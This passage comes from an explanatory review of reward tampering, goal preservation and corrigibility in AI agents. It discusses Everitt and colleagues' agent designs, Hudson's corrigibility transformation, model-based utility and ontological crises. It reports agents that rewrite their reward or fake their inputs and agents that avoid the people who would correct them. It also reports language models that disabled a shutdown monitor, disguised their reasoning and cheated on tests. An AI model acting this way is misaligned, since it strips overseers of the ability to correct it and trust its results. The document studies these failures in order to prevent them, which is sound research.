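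The designers may legitimately update $\Theta_t$ themselves. They hope it will come to match $\Theta_*$ under certain conditions, for example that the agent doesn't interfere with the program or the feedback that trains it. The agent tampers if it influences $\Theta_t$ by making one of these conditions fail. Asking the user an honest question would not count as tampering. In one of the paper's examples of tampering, a robot finds rocks easier to collect than diamonds, so it assures its user that people who ask for rocks will enjoy luxurious comforts in the afterlife. The definition of tampering is only as precise as the list of conditions, and designers may rely on some that they have never written down.

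The paper's running example is a small grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds towards a goal area. The reward at each step is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond}} \cdot (\text{diamonds in the area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \cdot (\text{rocks in the area})$$

The settings start at +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, which is what the user wants. Each setting has a special tile on the grid, and standing on that tile flips the setting between +1 and −1. Suppose there are one diamond and three rocks, and the area has room for all four. An agent that brings in only the diamond earns 1 per step. A standard reward maximiser instead flips the rock setting and then brings in everything, which earns 4 per step, although the intended reward is $1 - 3 = -2$.

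### Judging the future by the present reward function

The remedy changes one subscript. When a standard agent chooses an action at step $t$, it maximises the expected value of the first sum below. A current-reward-function optimiser maximises the expected value of the second:

$$\sum_{k>t} R(S_k;\, \Theta_k) \qquad\qquad \sum_{k>t} R(S_k;\, \Theta_t)$$

The second agent scores every future state with the reward function it has now. Filling the area with rocks scores −2 under the present setting, whatever the setting is by then, so the agent gains nothing by flipping the tile. It might prefer a different present setting, but $\Theta_t$ is already fixed when it acts.

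This remedy changes the agent's utility function. The agent no longer ranks futures by the reward it will receive, so the second of the five premises behind the claim doesn't hold for it. Much like the realistic and ignorant value functions, the remedy replaces the reward maximiser with an agent that wants something else. It therefore doesn't show that a reward maximiser would leave its reward function alone.

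The agent also needs what Everitt and colleagues call query access, the ability to find out what reward the reward function would give in any state without visiting it. This is often feasible, because the reward function is usually a program. Many systems take a shortcut that would undo the benefit: they learn to predict reward from the rewards they have received, then plan with the prediction. If such an agent steps on the tiles by accident a few times, an accurate predictor will learn that flipping them increases reward, which is in effect the signal hypothesis from Cohen's argument, and the agent will start to tamper.

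Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested the idea in a similar grid based on the puzzle game Baba Is You, where words on the board set the rules and the player can push the words around. The board had more rocks than diamonds. A standard learner soon learned to push the reward word and collect rocks, and it earned more reward than the current-function agent but collected far fewer diamonds. The current-function agent learned two value functions, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and used whichever the board currently specified, and it did not tamper. But the experimenters had told it which squares encoded the reward function, and identifying the equivalent parts of a robot or a data centre would be much harder. The agent could also still misjudge the state if something falsified its inputs.

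### Planning for later selves

A current-function agent can have different goals at different times. If it is rewarded for both rocks and diamonds until step 50 and only for diamonds from then on, it may haul rocks into the area and later haul them out again. This is time-inconsistency, which Everitt and colleagues analyse as if a different agent chose each action. There are two ways to handle it.

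A *TI-considering* agent plans for the possibility that its reward function will change. It works backward from the last step to the present, finding what it would do at each step under each possible reward function. In its diagram, today's action affects tomorrow's reward function, which affects tomorrow's action, which affects a state that today's reward function will score. The agent may therefore have a reason to keep its reward function the same. The diagram represents Omohundro's argument for goal preservation.

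A *TI-ignoring* agent, like the ignorant agent, chooses as if all its later actions will serve its present goal. In the diagram it plans with, tomorrow's action doesn't depend on tomorrow's reward function, so no path leads from that function to today's score. The agent is therefore indifferent to changes in that function.

Suppose the agent has 20 steps left. It can get the diamond into the area in 4 steps by crossing both tiles, or in 6 by going around them. The TI-ignoring agent expects 16 points from the short route and 14 from the detour, so it crosses the tiles. Crossing them reverses the settings, so the agent then leaves the diamond and fetches rocks. If three rocks sit in the area for the last 8 steps, the result is worth −24 under the original reward function. The TI-considering agent predicts this and takes the detour.

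Some common learning methods may already make an agent TI-considering or TI-ignoring. SARSA learns the value of an action given what the agent actually does next, which may make the agent TI-considering. Q-learning calculates that value as if the best action will follow, so it may produce a TI-ignoring agent.

Economists and philosophers have studied the same problem in people. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* calls Robert Strotz's 1956 article the classic paper on changing tastes, and *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* describes three responses that later theorists have identified. Suppose someone wants to save a bonus now but will want to spend it next month. A naive person ignores the coming change, leaves the money in her current account, and then spends it. A sophisticated person locks it in a savings account today. A resolute person leaves it in her current account and still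 sticks to her plan.

The TI-considering agent is a sophisticated chooser, and it protects its reward function for the same reason that the saver locks up her money. The TI-ignoring agent is a naive chooser, except that its designers built in the false forecast deliberately. A resolute agent would keep following its original reward function even if the program changed. It would have no reason to resist an update, but the update would not change its behaviour, so designers could not use one to correct it. It would also need a stored memory of its original reward function. As Everitt and colleagues observe, somebody could change that memory, so the analysis of an agent that optimises its current reward function applies to the memory too.

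*Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which most people were naive or resolute and very few were sophisticated. This is weak evidence about machines, but it suggests that an agent can have preferences and pursue them competently without planning around its own future changes.

### Three assumptions about the reward function

A TI-ignoring agent is indifferent to its future reward function only if that function is private, uninformative and state-based.

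*Private* means that the reward function affects the rest of the world only through the agent's own actions. This assumption fails in Omohundro's example of deterrence, where a rival reads the agent's code and reacts to it. The designers might also break it by inspecting the reward function and switching the agent off if they dislike it. The function then affects what happens next in a way the agent can't ignore, so the agent has a reason to make the function look acceptable.

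A reward function is *uninformative* if the agent can learn nothing useful from it about the rest of the world. Suppose the designers can see where some diamonds are hidden, and they raise the reward for diamonds only when there are many. An update would then help the agent decide where to search. By the rule about information, the agent might want to influence the updates so that they revealed more.

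The present reward function is *state-based* if it scores only the state of the rest of the world, regardless of what the reward function will be at the time. Omohundro's agent whose utility depends on its own stored utility function violates the state-based assumption. An ordinary reward maximiser also violates it, because it wants a high output from whatever reward function is running. The assumption therefore rules out the agent that the claim about seizing reward describes.

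Privacy may be the hardest of the three to guarantee for an advanced system, because people have good reason to examine what it wants and react to what they find.

### Treating updates as evidence

Both current-function agents take the reward function at face value. Everitt and colleagues describe two further designs in which the agent treats an update as evidence of the designers' intentions.

In *direct learning*, the intended reward function $\Theta_*$ is an unknown fact that the agent tries to discover. The designers give the agent a prior over the possible settings of $\Theta_*$ and a model of how likely each update would be under each setting. The agent uses Bayes' rule to revise its probabilities as it receives evidence. It scores a possible future by the expected value of $R(S_k; \Theta_*)$, given everything it would have observed by the end of that future.

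The agent can't change $\Theta_*$, because no arrow in the diagram leads to it from the agent's actions. The agent also can't expect to shift its beliefs in a convenient direction, because the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, equals its present belief. Dewey's value learner lacked this protection because its designers could choose any rule for turning a history into a goal.

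A programmer could easily implement this design incorrectly by having the agent form its best guess of $\Theta_*$ from the data so far and plan with that guess. Everitt and colleagues warn that this would produce a TI-ignoring agent. A true direct learner has to work out what it would learn in each imagined future and score that future accordingly, which gives it a reason to seek out good feedback.

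*Counterfactual learning* relies on a safe policy, a way of behaving that the designers trust not to disturb their feedback. The agent works out which reward function the designers would have installed if it had followed the safe policy, and uses that function to score what it actually does, which can differ from that policy. Tampering can't help the agent, because its real actions don't affect what would have happened under the safe policy.

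### Five agents, an expert and a fool

A variant of the grid shows how the five designs differ. The user may or may not want diamonds and may or may not want rocks, with all four combinations equally likely. An expert knows what the user wants and sets the reward function correctly. A fool likes everything and sets both values to +1. The reward function starts at +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, a factory setting that may be wrong, and the grid still has one diamond and three rocks.

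Bringing in exactly what the user wants yields 1, 3, 4 or 0 per step, depending on the user's wishes, for an average of 2. The table's last column gives the average intended reward per step once the agent has finished moving things.

| Design | What it does | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Goes to the fool, then brings in everything | 0 |
| TI-considering | Avoids both people and brings in the diamond | 0 |
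| TI-ignoring | Heads for the diamond and doesn't care whom it meets | 2 after the expert, 0 after the fool |
| Direct learning | Goes to the expert, then does what the user wants | 2 |
| Counterfactual learning, with a safe policy of visiting the expert | The same | 2 |

The standard agent chooses the fool because this guarantees an observed reward of 4 per step, against an average of 2 from the expert.

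The TI-considering agent scores the diamond alone at 1 per step. If the expert reset it, its later self would do what the user wanted, which the factory setting would score at 1, −3, −2 or 0, for an average of −1. A visit from the fool would score −2. So the agent avoids both, and it would prefer meeting the fool to meeting the expert only if the fool had already reset it. In a version of the grid where both people chase the agent, Everitt and colleagues expect it to run from both until one catches it, and then only from the other.

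How well the TI-ignoring agent does depends on luck. Its designers have to make correct feedback much more likely than incorrect feedback and prevent mistakes from reinforcing themselves. One meeting with the fool could do lasting damage if it led the agent to keep going back to him.

For the direct learner, acting without information is worth 0 on average, because each object is as likely to be unwanted as wanted. Asking the fool doesn't help, because he says the same thing whatever the user wants. The expert's answer raises the average to 2, so a short detour to see him is worthwhile. This depends on the agent knowing which person is the fool. If its designers had modelled both people as reliable, it would believe whichever one it met.

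The counterfactual learner also visits the expert, because it needs to learn what he would have said. Its weakness is that it depends on the safe policy. If that policy led past the fool, the agent would conclude that it should bring in everything.

### What it costs to accept correction

AI safety researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or shut it down. The TI-ignoring agent is corrigible in a weak sense, because it has no reason to block an update. But it is indifferent to every change to its reward function, including those caused by accidents or sabotage. It also has no reason to repair the update channel if it breaks, and might destroy the channel by accident.

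Everitt and colleagues give an example in which this indifference leads to harm. An agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop. It knows that the user wants only a million diamonds and will try to change its reward function after that. It starts the process anyway, because its current reward function rewards every diamond. The agent accepts the update when it arrives, but the process keeps making diamonds.

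A direct learner would not start the process, because it expects the user to object, and that expectation is already evidence about $\Theta_*$. It keeps one goal throughout, predicts its later behaviour correctly and still welcomes correction, so a stable agent need not resist changes to its reward function. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) describes a related earlier result, the Off-Switch Game, in which an agent unsure of a person's wishes accepts shutdown because it infers from the request that shutting down is best. Hudson adds that this need not hold when the parties have only partial information.

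The direct learner's corrigibility also has limits. Once it is confident that it knows $\Theta_*$, it gains little from further feedback. And if the designers discover that their model of the feedback was wrong, they will want to rewrite that model. The rewrite would change what later versions of the agent conclude from the evidence, so the agent, judging by its current model, would have a reason to resist. Everitt and colleagues note that designers can make an agent consider or ignore future changes to other parts of itself, such as its beliefs. Direct learning thus removes the conflict over the reward function, but the agent and its designers may still disagree about how it should learn that function.

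Designers can apply the TI-ignoring idea to other things they don't want an agent to manipulate. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, discuss content recommenders that can get more clicks by changing what users like. With a path-specific objective, the system doesn't optimise along any path through the user's preferences, so it doesn't try to change them, though it may still do so as a side effect. Penalising the system for changing preferences would instead give it a reason to stop users from developing new interests.

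Hudson proposes designing a goal that leads the agent to accept updates. The agent can refuse any update without penalty, so it has no reason to avoid updates in ways that would sacrifice value. The designers then reward each action by its predicted long-run value *if the agent refused updates*, and add a small bonus for accepting them.

Suppose an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request on its way to a target, and it can first make a detour to a button that disables the requests. Going straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them, while the detour is worth 9 either way. With a bonus of 0.1, the values are as follows.

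| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The transformed agent goes straight to the target and accepts any shutdown request. Hudson proves that, until somebody sends an update, the transformed agent does as well on the original goal as the original agent would. The proof assumes that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on which goal it has.

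The transformed goal is completely myopic, meaning that the agent cares only about the reward for its next action, which it receives before carrying the action out. Long-term planning enters only through the predictions that set the rewards. The transformation also doesn't strictly discourage the agent from blocking updates when it would lose no reward by doing so. Hudson covers any new agents that the first one builds by assuming a known list of the actions that create incorrigible agents.

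Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning showed that they intended to cheat. When told they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time without the transformed goal and 1% of the time with it. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to 0.1%. Models with the transformed goal still cheated about 92% of the time, which is expected, since the method makes a goal open to correction but doesn't improve it. The test shows that models can follow such an instruction, which is easier than training a system to have such a goal.

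### A demand of rationality or a choice of design?

Omohundro expected almost any sufficiently advanced agent to preserve its goals. Gallow gives this view qualified support in *Instrumental Divergence*, finding that instrumental rationality biases an agent towards preserving its desires even if they are chosen at random. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent can drop an end without ever failing to adopt suitable means to its ends, which is how the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines such rationality.

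Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, but she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. She paints on the first day without pressing the button, and on the second day she stops. By then she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't failing at anything she wants. In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replied that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides against the button, because she still wants the wall blue and is rejecting something she needs to do to get it.

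The dispute is over how Marian ranks possible futures. If she scores the second day by the goal she has now, she should press the button. If she instead scores each day by the goal she will have on that day, she should switch to whatever goal is easiest to satisfy, as the hedonistic agent does. One of the paper's authors suggested in the discussion that an agent may also look ahead with its present goal but disregard any failure that happens when it no longer has that goal. Marian would then expect no relevant failures whether or not she presses the button, so she would have no reason to prefer one choice over the other.

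All three rankings are consistent, so the timing argument shows that having a goal doesn't by itself commit an agent to keeping it. But the argument gives little reason to expect agents that give up their goals. An agent that is indifferent to the button will leave some walls half painted, and people who build an agent for long projects will usually want one that finishes them.

Even an agent that scores the future by its present goal won't guard that goal unless it also correctly predicts what its later selves will do. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't predict this correctly, and in the 20-step example it did much worse by its own standard as a result. If rationality requires accurate forecasts, the agent is irrational, and its designers have accepted that flaw to keep it open to correction. The flaw may be hard to maintain. The agent has no reason to fix it, because it already expects its later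 selves to do what it wants now, but Everitt and colleagues caution that an agent might accidentally learn a TI-considering model of the world, since that model is the accurate one. Training could also push it that way whenever agents that protect their reward function perform better.

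## Can an agent's goal be about the world instead of its own inputs?

An agent that judges the future by its present reward function gains nothing by rewriting that function, but it may still gain by feeding the function false information. The can-collecting robot could tape a picture of a full bin over its camera lens. To remove this incentive, its designers need to give it a goal that depends on what is in the bin, not on what the camera shows. This is difficult because the robot knows about the bin only through its camera.

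### Scoring whole histories

Dewey's 2011 work on value learning also describes a simpler agent, the observation-utility maximiser. It receives no rewards. Its designers give it a utility function $U$ that scores every possible history of actions and observations, and it takes the action with the highest expected score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid a)\, U(h)$$

Because $U$ is part of the agent's definition, the agent has no reward channel to seize.

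If $U$ depends only on the observations in a history, the agent may still delude itself, as Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker does. Dewey's formula also lets $U$ depend on the agent's actions, so designers could deduct points whenever the robot covers its lens. Alex Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, objects that such a rule would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any flaw in it. For example, a robot that loses points for covering its lens could ask a visitor to hold up the picture instead.

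In a sense, a perfect rule exists. Everitt and colleagues consider history-based reward functions, whose input is the agent's whole history. Since the history includes every action, such a function can check whether the agent has followed a particular deterministic policy so far. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, rewarding the agent only while it follows that policy gives it a reason to do the task and no reason to falsify its inputs. In one of their grids, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own lens. The function rewards the agent only if it takes one step up, moves right to the diamond's goal area and stops.

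This result has little practical use, because designers who could write down the right policy could run it. They want a function that detects when the job is done and leaves the agent to find a good way of doing it. A history-based function also can't prevent its own replacement, because once the agent has installed a different reward function, the original no longer determines the agent's reward.

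### Scoring what happens outside the agent

Mennen's proposal is to change what the utility function scores. Each of AIXI's candidate programs determines everything that happens in a possible world, including events the agent can't observe. The utility function can therefore score the program together with the agent's actions:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, U(q, a^{\pi,q})$$

Here $a^{\pi,q}$ is the sequence of actions that the policy $\pi$ would take in the world $q$.

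Suppose the robot can either collect cans all day, with an 80% chance of filling the bin, or tape the picture over its lens, with a 5% chance that somebody else fills the bin. If the robot scores 1 for seeing a full bin, taping is worth 1 and collecting is worth 0.8. If it scores 1 for worlds in which the bin is full, taping is worth only 0.05. The robot still expects to see a full bin after taping up the picture, but the bin is empty in most of the worlds that fit this history.

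Mathematically, this is still a way of scoring histories. For an agent with a finite lifetime, the same choices result from giving each complete history $h$ the score

$$u(h) = \frac{\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, U(q, a(h))}{\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}}$$

where both sums run over the programs that would have produced the observations in $h$, given its actions $a(h)$. The score is the average of $U$ over the worlds the agent might be in. So Dewey's formula already allows for goals about the world. What Mennen's version adds is a way to get the scores without listing every trick in advance. The agent's own understanding of what pictures and lenses do determines how much an image of a full bin counts.

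The drawback is that $U$ has to assign a value to the events in any program, and programs don't come with labels showing which part represents a bin. The programs' weights also depend only on their length and on how well they predict the agent's observations. Two programs might predict every image equally well, even though cans in one of them cease to exist when they leave the camera's view. The agent couldn't learn from any observation which program is true, so its choice would depend on its initial preference for the shorter one.

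### Hibbard's two small worlds

Earlier in 2012, Hibbard had proposed a version in which the agent settles on a single model of its environment. The agent first finds the program that best explains its history, and then computes utility from the internal states of that program:

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\, \rho(q), \qquad u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Here $\rho(q)$ is the agent's initial probability for the program $q$, and $z$ is a possible history of the model's internal states. Hibbard took the idea from his own motives. He cares whether his dogs are happy. When they are out of sight and quiet, he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy. When he watches a film, he uses what he sees to update his picture of a make-believe world, so the film doesn't mislead him.

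He tested the proposal on two artificial worlds. In both, the agent's goal during an initial training period is to learn how the world works, and it then switches to its permanent goal.

The first world has three hidden true-or-false variables. They follow fixed rules, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent can observe two of the variables and scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It also has a delusion box, which lets it replace both observations with values it chooses. Without the box, it can always guess correctly, because the third variable copies a value that the agent saw one step earlier. With the box on, it can't see when a variable has taken the wrong value, and the errors accumulate. Under Hibbard's rules, its best guess after 100 steps would be right only about 66% of the time, and its accuracy would keep falling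 towards 50%. The agent's model predicts this loss, so the agent doesn't use the box.

In the second world, the agent observes a variable that takes a new random value every fourth step and otherwise stays the same. The agent scores 1 if its previous action matches the variable's current value. It can guarantee a match on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, so it averages $0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.875$. If it always used the box, it would average 0.5.

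A small change to this second goal would reverse the result. Suppose the agent scored 1 when its previous action matched the value it *observes*. It could then set the box to display whatever it had just guessed and score 1 at every step.

Hibbard argues that an agent with a model-based utility function has to keep observing the world because it needs accurate estimates of the world to score well. He makes an exception for deterministic worlds, where an agent that already has an accurate model can predict everything without looking. Such an agent places no extra value on further observation, so it would have no reason either to avoid the box or to use it.

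Both examples somewhat favour this explanation because the goal is to guess correctly, which makes information valuable by design, and nothing the agent does affects the variable it is guessing. A robot that wants a full bin has a more basic reason not to tape up the picture, which is that doing so puts no cans in the bin. It values a clear view only because that helps it collect cans. Hibbard acknowledges that his argument rests on examples and doesn't prove that a broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. His theorem about self-modification, described earlier, gives such agents a reason to keep their goals.

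### What designers have to supply

An agent's original code can't contain a model the agent hasn't learned yet, so designers have to write the goal as a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent then has to find the parts of its learned model that match "John Smith" and "healthy". The specification could include text, images, sounds or tables of numbers.

Hibbard distinguishes three situations. If designers know the environment completely, as in chess, they can program both the model and the goal in advance. If they know something about it, as with the physical world, they can write specifications. If they know nothing about it, they can't write a model-based utility function. He argues that the alternatives do no better in this last case, because a reward signal helps only if it is an accurate guide to what the agent should do, and designers who know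 that it is accurate already know something significant about the environment.

A specification can also match nothing in the agent's model, in which case the agent may fail or keep learning in search of a match. A specification that matches several things may be more dangerous. For example, a robot that predicts its surroundings well will represent both the cans in the bin and the sensor that counts them. If the designers explain what they want with examples in which the sensor's count is always correct, the specification fits both. This is the ambiguity between Cohen's world and signal hypotheses, but here it arises when the agent interprets its goal. A robot that matches "cans collected" to the sensor reading will have a reason to tamper with the sensor.

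The model also has to be accurate. In a 2013 note, Hibbard gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. He says agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. That is true, but even a model that predicts the agent's observations very well can leave it unclear which part of the model the designers meant.

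### Beliefs as the input to a reward function

Everitt and colleagues restate Hibbard's idea as belief-based rewards. A planning agent often keeps a belief state $B_t$, a summary of everything in its history that helps it to predict what comes next. This could be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The reward function takes the belief state as its input in place of the latest observation:

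$$R_t = R(B_t;\, \Theta)$$

The agent's observations then affect its reward only by informing its beliefs.

This creates a new weak point, because the reward function has to interpret the belief state. Suppose the robot's model stores the probability that the bin is full, followed by the probability that it is empty, and the reward equals the first number. When the robot is 90% sure that the bin is full, its belief state is (0.9, 0.1) and its reward is 0.9. If further training reverses the order of the two probabilities, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9) and earns a reward of 0.1. The robot now does best by keeping the bin empty, although neither the world nor the reward function has changed.

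An agent can plan for changes to its model or ignore them, as it can with changes to its reward function. An agent that plans for them may have a reason to preserve its present model, or to make sure that any new model comes with a matching reward function. At worst, it would resist training that made its predictions more accurate. An agent that ignores future changes has no reason to interfere with its model if the reward function stays fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. But it doesn't prevent the reversal in the example, so its designers would have to check after every round of training that the reward function still interprets the agent's beliefs correctly.

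Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards can solve input tampering if the reward function correctly determines from the agent's beliefs whether the task is complete. If it doesn't, the agent may look for beliefs that the reward function scores incorrectly.

The beliefs must also contain the relevant information, which isn't guaranteed when the agent learns its model by predicting observations. Tracking the diamonds improves the model's predictions only if some future observation could reveal where they are. In the grid where the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its lens, trying to add a fifth picture removes them all and restores its view, so the model predicts better if it tracks the real diamonds. If the pictures were permanent, the model might stop tracking the diamonds once the pictures were in place. Designers can guard against this by giving reward only when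 the agent's beliefs make it clear that the task is done, which gives the agent a reason to keep its view clear.

A belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward function could reproduce any belief-based one. The advantage of using beliefs is that the agent has already done most of the work of interpreting its history.

### AIXI with other goals

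Mennen and Hibbard each proposed one kind of goal. In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter asked more generally what goals an agent like AIXI can have. They replaced its sum of rewards with a utility function over histories, which need not involve rewards, and proved that a best policy exists if the function is continuous. Continuity roughly means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they are identical for long enough at the start.

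Without continuity there may be no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$. Pressing it one step later is always worth more, but an agent that never presses it gets nothing. Mennen used nearly the same example in 2012 and imposed a similar condition.

Using a general utility function also requires choosing whether to treat AIXI's missing probability as a chance of death or as ignorance about what comes next. If it is a chance of death, the utility function has to assign values to histories that end. If it is ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter value a policy by its worst case over all the ways of filling in the missing probability, using a formula called the Choquet integral.

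The choice can change what the agent does. In one example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time the agent takes it, there is a 50% chance that the inputs stop before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$.

| Reading of missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
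| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |

On the death reading, the agent should choose action 1. On the ignorance reading, action 2 is better, because the smallest reward in this environment is 1, so the worst case is a reward of 1 at every later step. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, the two readings give the same value, because the worst case is a reward of 0 forever. Wyeth and Hutter prove that AIXI's usual value formula equals the Choquet integral under these conditions. They don't claim that ignorance justifies pessimism, and suggest that a well-motivated way of redistributing the missing probability might be better.

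Under the ignorance reading, a program can approximate the best achievable value from below whenever the utility function is continuous and can itself be approximated from below. The program's estimates rise towards the true value, though there is generally no way to tell how close they are. The death reading doesn't always allow this, for example when rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter note that this advantage of the ignorance reading doesn't directly improve the known results on approximating AIXI.

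These theorems show that an agent can learn and plan as AIXI does without seeking reward. But the utility function scores histories, so the theory covers goal-seekers that delude themselves as well as agents that care about cans. A goal about the world has to be turned into a score for histories using the averaging formula above, which divides by the total weight of all the programs that fit the history. No algorithm can compute that total exactly, so the resulting utility function may not meet the conditions of the computability theorem.

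### When the model changes underneath the goal

The most serious objection to goals about the world is that they refer to parts of a model the agent will revise. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, which may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, it has to translate its goal before it can plan. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis (an ontology is a model's account of what exists).

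A reward maximiser like AIXI avoids the problem, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same even when the agent's model of the world changes. Reward is therefore an attractive way to specify a goal, but De Blanc finds it unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world, and reward is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate.

His own proposal is to translate the goal automatically. If $U_0$ gives the utility of each state in the old model, the utility of a state $s'$ in the new one is

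$$U_1(s') = \sum_{s} \phi(s \mid s')\, U_0(s)$$

where $\phi(s \mid s')$ says how far the new state $s'$ corresponds to the old state $s$. To find $\phi$, de Blanc looks for translations in both directions that let each model imitate the other. Translating a state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same answer as predicting it in the new model. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations.

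He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that there are five positions. The program matched each end, and each position next to an end, with its counterpart, and split the new middle position about equally between the two old middle positions. The translated goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. This was the best of ten runs, and the program also found several worse solutions.

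De Blanc requires the translation to depend on how the states behave, not on their labels. This approach would also handle the reversed belief state in the earlier example, because swapping the order of two numbers changes only the labels. It would fail if the two states behaved identically, because nothing would then distinguish them.

The corridor is a much easier case than temperature because each important feature of the old model has an obvious counterpart in the new one. When there is no good counterpart, the method still returns the closest match it finds, even if the designers would reject it. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and motors stay the same. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

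Hibbard's partial reply is that people seem to manage this. We learn a model of the world, attach our motives to parts of it, such as our mothers, and keep learning all our lives. He also expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write specifications flexible enough to find a match in the agent's model. Another option is to leave the agent uncertain about which translation is right and let it gather evidence, as a value learner does, but the designers then have to specify what counts as evidence.

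The objection shows that a goal about the world is hard to specify and may go wrong as the agent learns, but not that such a goal is incoherent or that an agent with one will end up seeking reward. The robot with the reversed belief state wants an empty bin, which is a bad goal but gives it no reason to take over a sensor. It becomes the kind of agent the claim describes only if its goal becomes attached to the sensor or to something else in the reward process.

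### The experience machine

Robert Nozick described a similar choice for people in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). A machine could give you any experience you like, such as writing a great novel, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Once inside, you would believe it was really happening. Nozick argued that we would not use the machine, and that this shows something matters to us besides our experiences.

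Refusing to enter the machine can be rational if utility measures what a person wants rather than how much pleasure they feel. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook on decision theory, explains that identifying utility with pleasure turns the theory into a form of psychological hedonism, the view that people are ultimately motivated only by their own pleasure and pain. Suppose the novel is all you care about, and you have a 30% chance of writing it if you stay outside. Staying outside is then worth 0.3. The machine is worth 1 if you want the experience of having written the novel, but 0 if you want the novel to exist. You make this judgement before you enter, when you can still predict that the machine will make you falsely believe you wrote it.

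The same point matters for belief-based rewards. Inside the machine you would sincerely believe that you had written the novel, so if you scored the future by what you would believe then, you would enter. Everitt and colleagues have the agent use its present model to compute its future beliefs from everything that will have happened, including its own actions. Beliefs computed this way take into account that you entered the machine.

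Nozick's machine is an imperfect comparison for the delusion box because people in the machine forget that they are there, whereas Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker can know exactly what it has done and still prefer it. Hibbard's comparison with drug addiction differs from both because addiction can change a person's goals, while the delusion box changes only what the agent observes. In his 2013 note, Hibbard says he avoids methamphetamine addiction because he predicts that, once addicted, he would stop caring about his health and his wife.

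We also can't be sure how much to conclude from people's refusal to enter the machine. They might distrust it or be attached to the lives they already have, and many of them do pay for convincing appearances. Everitt and colleagues list virtual reality as a real example of input tampering, since people use it partly to fool their own sense of reward. At most, the thought experiment shows that an agent can understand a perfect illusion, be able to enter it and still have a consistent reason to stay out. The people in the thought experiment already care about novels and friends, whereas designers would have to find a way to make an artificial agent care about such things.

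## Do the results hold for an agent that is part of the world it acts on?

In most of these models, something outside the world picks the agent's actions. A real robot picks its actions with a computer inside its own body, which can overheat, run out of memory or receive new software from a technician. Researchers call such an agent *embedded*. AIXI is at the opposite extreme. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them.

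### What AIXI can and can't represent

AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take in its actions and return observations and rewards. Such a program can easily model a delusion box, because the box changes only the program's output, making the reward always 1 after certain actions. So AIXI can represent everything it needs to predict that tampering would increase its reward.

AIXI can't represent a change to its own policy. Suppose a technician offers to install software that makes the robot sit still forever. AIXI evaluates the offer by assuming that it will pick the best available action at every later step. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as inputs rather than producing them, so none can contradict this assumption. The nearest substitute is a program in which the wheels stop responding after the technician's visit. That would give the offer a suitably low value, but it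 treats the change as a fault in the wheels. AIXI might arrive at this hypothesis by watching technicians visit other robots. Its experience with its own wheels doesn't support the hypothesis, since they have always responded.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), Orseau and Ring conclude that AIXI can't predict, even in principle, that people will give it more efficient code. They warn that an agent unaware that its computer or memory could change may take serious risks. For example, a robot that rewired its reward sensor might cut the power to its own processor.

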